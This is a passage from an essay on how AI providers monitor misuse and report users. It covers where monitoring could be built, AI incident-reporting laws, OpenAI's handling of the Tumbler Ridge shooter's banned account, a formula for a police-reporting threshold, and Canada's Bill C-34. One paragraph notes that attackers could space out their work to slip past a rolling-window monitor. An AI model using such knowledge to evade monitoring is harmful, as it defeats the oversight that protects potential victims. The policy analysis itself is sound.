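The frameworks are a poor guide to what companies do, as Sidhu and colleagues acknowledge. Meta's framework doesn't explicitly describe any of the surveyed practices, yet both outside leads that OpenAI credited in its 2026 threat reports came from Meta or its subsidiary WhatsApp. The survey doesn't credit Anthropic's framework with monitoring users, but Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) says the company banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of the year. The gap on tracing is more likely to reflect what companies do, because a watermark is of little use to outsiders who don't know it exists.

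### Four places to build monitoring

The best argument for monitoring at the provider is that the provider can see many customers' prompts in one place and can stop misuse directly. Seeing the prompts together let Anthropic link GTG-1002's attacks on separate organisations. The main drawback is that software must inspect the private conversations of millions of people who have done nothing wrong. The provider also has a commercial interest in what it finds, and its monitoring doesn't cover open models running elsewhere.

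A deployer knows what its normal work looks like, and that knowledge resolved the METR theft. It also has its own logs already, so nobody else needs to read them. But many deployers have nobody to monitor them. A bank has a security department that can investigate an odd burst of requests at 3 a.m., but the tyre shop in Brazil that received a $14,000 Gemini bill presumably had no such department.

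Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards divides the work of detecting incidents between Anthropic and its customers, who can keep their own logs and review any flags. Anthropic designed it with more than 100 customers and a group whose members include the security chiefs of the largest US banks. Customers can choose separately whether to store the data themselves, hold the encryption keys and rely on fully automated review. One weakness is that the software examines only a rolling window of traffic. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that Anthropic doesn't say how long the window is, so customers can't tell how far apart an attacker would have to space the work to avoid detection.

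Neither party can see a campaign spread across several providers, which is the strongest reason for a shared body that pools signals. Suppose an operator sends 30 suspicious requests to each of three providers' models, and each provider opens an investigation at 50. None of them investigates, but a shared body could add up the counts and see 90, if it knew that the same operator held all three accounts. To help it find out, providers could send it the email addresses, payment details and server addresses behind accounts they had banned or suspected, and it could look for matches.

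Providers might scramble those details first, so that the body could match them without seeing names. But simple scrambling offers limited protection, because anyone can scramble a list of likely email addresses the same way and compare the results. Sharing would also spread mistakes. If one provider wrongly banned a security tester and the others acted on the signal, the tester could lose access to every major model at once. Sidhu and colleagues list the division of responsibility among the parties as an open problem.

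Reporting to a shared body already works for one narrow kind of misuse. According to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page, the company sent 126,597 child-safety reports to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children between January and June 2026, or about 700 a day. The centre passes such reports on to the police. Sexual images of children are illegal in themselves, so a provider can report one without working out what the user intended. A request to scan a network for weaknesses, or a violent short story, would give a shared body much weaker evidence of misuse.

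Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, argues for a public authority. In *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, Bond (2026) quotes his complaint that the only people examining companies' safety systems are those who profit from them. An authority can compel a company to hand over records, and it doesn't lose a customer when it acts. The main drawback is that a government might collect its citizens' conversations with chatbots. An authority also detects very little by itself, and unless it runs its own monitors inside companies, it depends on what they have already noticed and decided to pass on.

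### What companies must report by law

Reporting laws settle part of that decision for the company. The main AI laws in the EU, California and New York set these deadlines:

| Law | Who must report | Deadline | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 10 days for a death; 15 days otherwise | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
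| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Without undue delay | In force |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | 72 hours | Due to take effect in January 2027 |

High-risk systems under the EU AI Act include those that companies and governments use for decisions such as whom to hire or who gets credit, and AI safety components in products such as medical devices. Article 72 requires providers of these systems to collect and analyse data on how they perform in use, some of it from deployers. Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to national authorities, and they would find few to report without this monitoring.

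An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems used in listed areas such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products. Until then, Europe's most detailed deadlines for reporting AI incidents have little practical effect.

The duties on general-purpose models already apply. Developers of the most capable ones must track and document serious incidents and report them to the European Commission's AI Office. A voluntary code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply, adds deadlines, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model, such as the theft of its weights. This wider scope may explain why OpenAI notified the EU about the Hugging Face intrusion even though California's law didn't require a report.

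An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act tied safety incidents to the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or to $1 billion in damage. Legislators later replaced that with California's definition, so a developer can largely use one test for both states.

Much of the misuse that providers find falls outside these reporting rules. A romance scam run through ChatGPT isn't a critical safety incident in California or New York, and neither is a stolen customer key, a covert influence campaign or the copying of a model through thousands of fake accounts. GTG-1002's espionage would probably not count either, since nobody was hurt and nobody lost control of the model. The EU's wording is broader, because an infringement of fundamental rights can qualify, but applying it to an ordinary fraud would take some argument. If an assistant is manipulated into leaking customers' details, the company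 responsible for the data may instead have to tell the regulator under European data protection law, generally within 72 hours.

These AI laws also send reports to officials. None of them requires a provider to warn the person or company in danger.

California's 24-hour rule applies only to critical safety incidents, so it doesn't cover a user who seems to be planning a murder. Someone who talks to a chatbot about shooting people hasn't stolen a model's weights or caused it to escape control, and the catastrophic-risk part of the definition concerns harm to more than 50 people or over $1 billion in damage. In the case that has done most to make reporting users to the police a political issue, the provider had found the user and a person had read the conversations, but no AI law specified what the company should do next.

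### The account OpenAI banned before Tumbler Ridge

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed five students and a teacher at the local secondary school before killing herself. About two dozen other people were injured.

OpenAI banned the suspect's ChatGPT account eight months before the mass shooting in Canada, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported ten days after the attack. Its automated systems had flagged the account in June 2025. According to Mother Jones (2026), extensive activity involving gun violence scenarios alarmed members of a safety team. The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026) reports that about a dozen employees reviewed the account and some recommended telling the police,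 but the company's leaders decided against it.

OpenAI says the conversations did not meet its threshold. O’Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that reviewers "did not identify credible and imminent planning". OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after the shooting.

People affected by the attack dispute that account in court. Seven families sued in April, and people who were at the school filed another 30 complaints in September. They allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat to real people and that executives responsible for public relations overruled them. OpenAI denies this and says neither politics nor public relations played any part. No court has decided who is right. Both sides agree that the monitor worked and that a person read what it found, so better detection in June 2025 would not by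 itself have changed the outcome.

Detection did fail later, when the shooter opened a second account after the ban and OpenAI's system for recognising banned users did not detect it. The company found the account only after her name became public. *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) summarises a November investigation by Mother Jones, which alleges that ChatGPT gave her advice on 3D-printed weapon accessories in the months before the attack. If those conversations came after June, they were presumably on the second account.

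The ban may therefore have made her harder to watch. Unlike the police, a provider has no way to follow a person after closing their account.

OpenAI had already changed its criteria by the time of O'Leary's letter in late February. Experts in mental health and behaviour now help with difficult cases, and reviewers can refer a user to police even if the user hasn't discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. The company says that under the new criteria it would have reported the account it banned in June 2025. It also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks on how sensitive its automated systems should be. In April, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the police (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*).

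### How low to set the bar for telling the police

Someone planning a shooting has no reason to tell a chatbot the date and place, so a provider that waits for those details will miss dangerous people. The police may also have information the provider lacks. Israel National News reports that officers had visited the shooter's home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed firearms. OpenAI could not have learned this from her chats, which the police did not know about. Together, the police history and the chats would have looked more serious than either did alone.

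How certain a provider should be before it reports someone depends on what a report can achieve. Let p be the chance that a flagged user will attack someone, and q the chance that a report would prevent the attack. Let H be the harm of an attack, and C the harm that a needless report does to someone harmless. Reporting does more good than harm when:

p × q × H > (1 − p) × C

Suppose an attack is 1,000 times as bad as a needless report, and a report would prevent one attack in ten. If someone has probability p of attacking and a needless report does harm C, reporting them prevents an expected harm of 100p × C and risks an expected harm of (1 − p) × C. The provider should therefore report anyone whose chance of attacking is above 1 in 101, or about 1%. These numbers are invented, but a rule that requires credible and imminent planning surely sets a higher threshold.

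If a report would prevent only one attack in 100, the threshold rises to 1 in 11, or about 9%. The earlier police visits complicate both sides' arguments. They suggest that officers would have had reason to take a tip from OpenAI seriously, but officers who already knew about her, and had once removed firearms, did not prevent the attack. Much of the evidence on this question is in Canada, which is partly why OpenAI wants the lawsuits moved there, according to MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026).

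At a 1% reporting threshold, a user who only just meets it has a 99% chance of being harmless. Microsoft's security team advises AI incident responders that "the cost of escalating unnecessarily is minor". That is good advice inside a company, where a false alarm wastes a colleague's time. When a company reports a customer to the police, a false alarm harms someone who may have been writing a thriller, or who may have told a chatbot about violent thoughts because they had nobody else to tell. If people learn that such conversations lead to a visit from armed officers, some who need help will stop asking for it.

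The volume of reports could also be a problem. Anthropic's 11.4 million bans average about 63,000 a day. Most of them probably had nothing to do with violence, but if the company referred even 1% to the police, it would send more than 600 reports a day. Estimating p is also very hard, because a provider rarely learns what a banned user did next.

Geist (2026), in *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI*, objects on principle. Only the user and the provider can see a chatbot conversation, so Geist compares it to an email or a search query rather than a social media post. An earlier Canadian online harms bill exempted private messages and generally exempted companies from having to search for harmful content. Its drafters added those protections after critics of a 2021 proposal warned that requiring quick reports to the police would encourage companies to report too much.

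Geist's argument is stronger against a duty to search conversations than against a duty to report what employees have already read. In June 2025 OpenAI had already done the searching, so its silence could protect only the shooter's privacy. But the two duties are hard to separate, because a company that must report whatever its reviewers find can reduce its legal risk by reviewing less. Lawmakers could prevent that only by requiring companies to search.

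CIPPIC, a Canadian internet law clinic, blames the failure on Parliament, which had set no clear rules for what AI companies must do when their systems detect potentially dangerous behaviour. In September 2026, British Columbia announced a lawsuit against OpenAI in California over the company's failure to notify the police, according to *Attorney General’s statement on B.C. filing legal action against OpenAI* (2026), published in the Rossland Telegraph. The province has also asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to ensure accountability for AI, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge AI chat* (2026).

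### What Canada's bill would require

The federal government introduced its own proposal, Bill C-34, in June 2026. Under the text published by the Parliament of Canada, if a user expressed an intention to kill or seriously harm someone, a large chatbot service would have to interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service where they could speak to a person. The chatbot provisions contain no duty to tell the police, though later regulations could add measures for these situations.

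Companies would instead have to disclose their criteria for notifying the police, "if any", and how many times they had done so. A company could comply by stating that it has no criteria and has never notified the police, although few would want to publish that after Tumbler Ridge. *Bill C-34* (2026), a summary by the law firm Torys, gives the maximum fine for breaking the rules as 5% of global revenue or C$20 million, whichever is greater.

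A new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, would receive the circumstances of each notification. The public version would have to omit those circumstances, so outsiders could compare how often companies notified the police but could not tell whether they had reported the right people.
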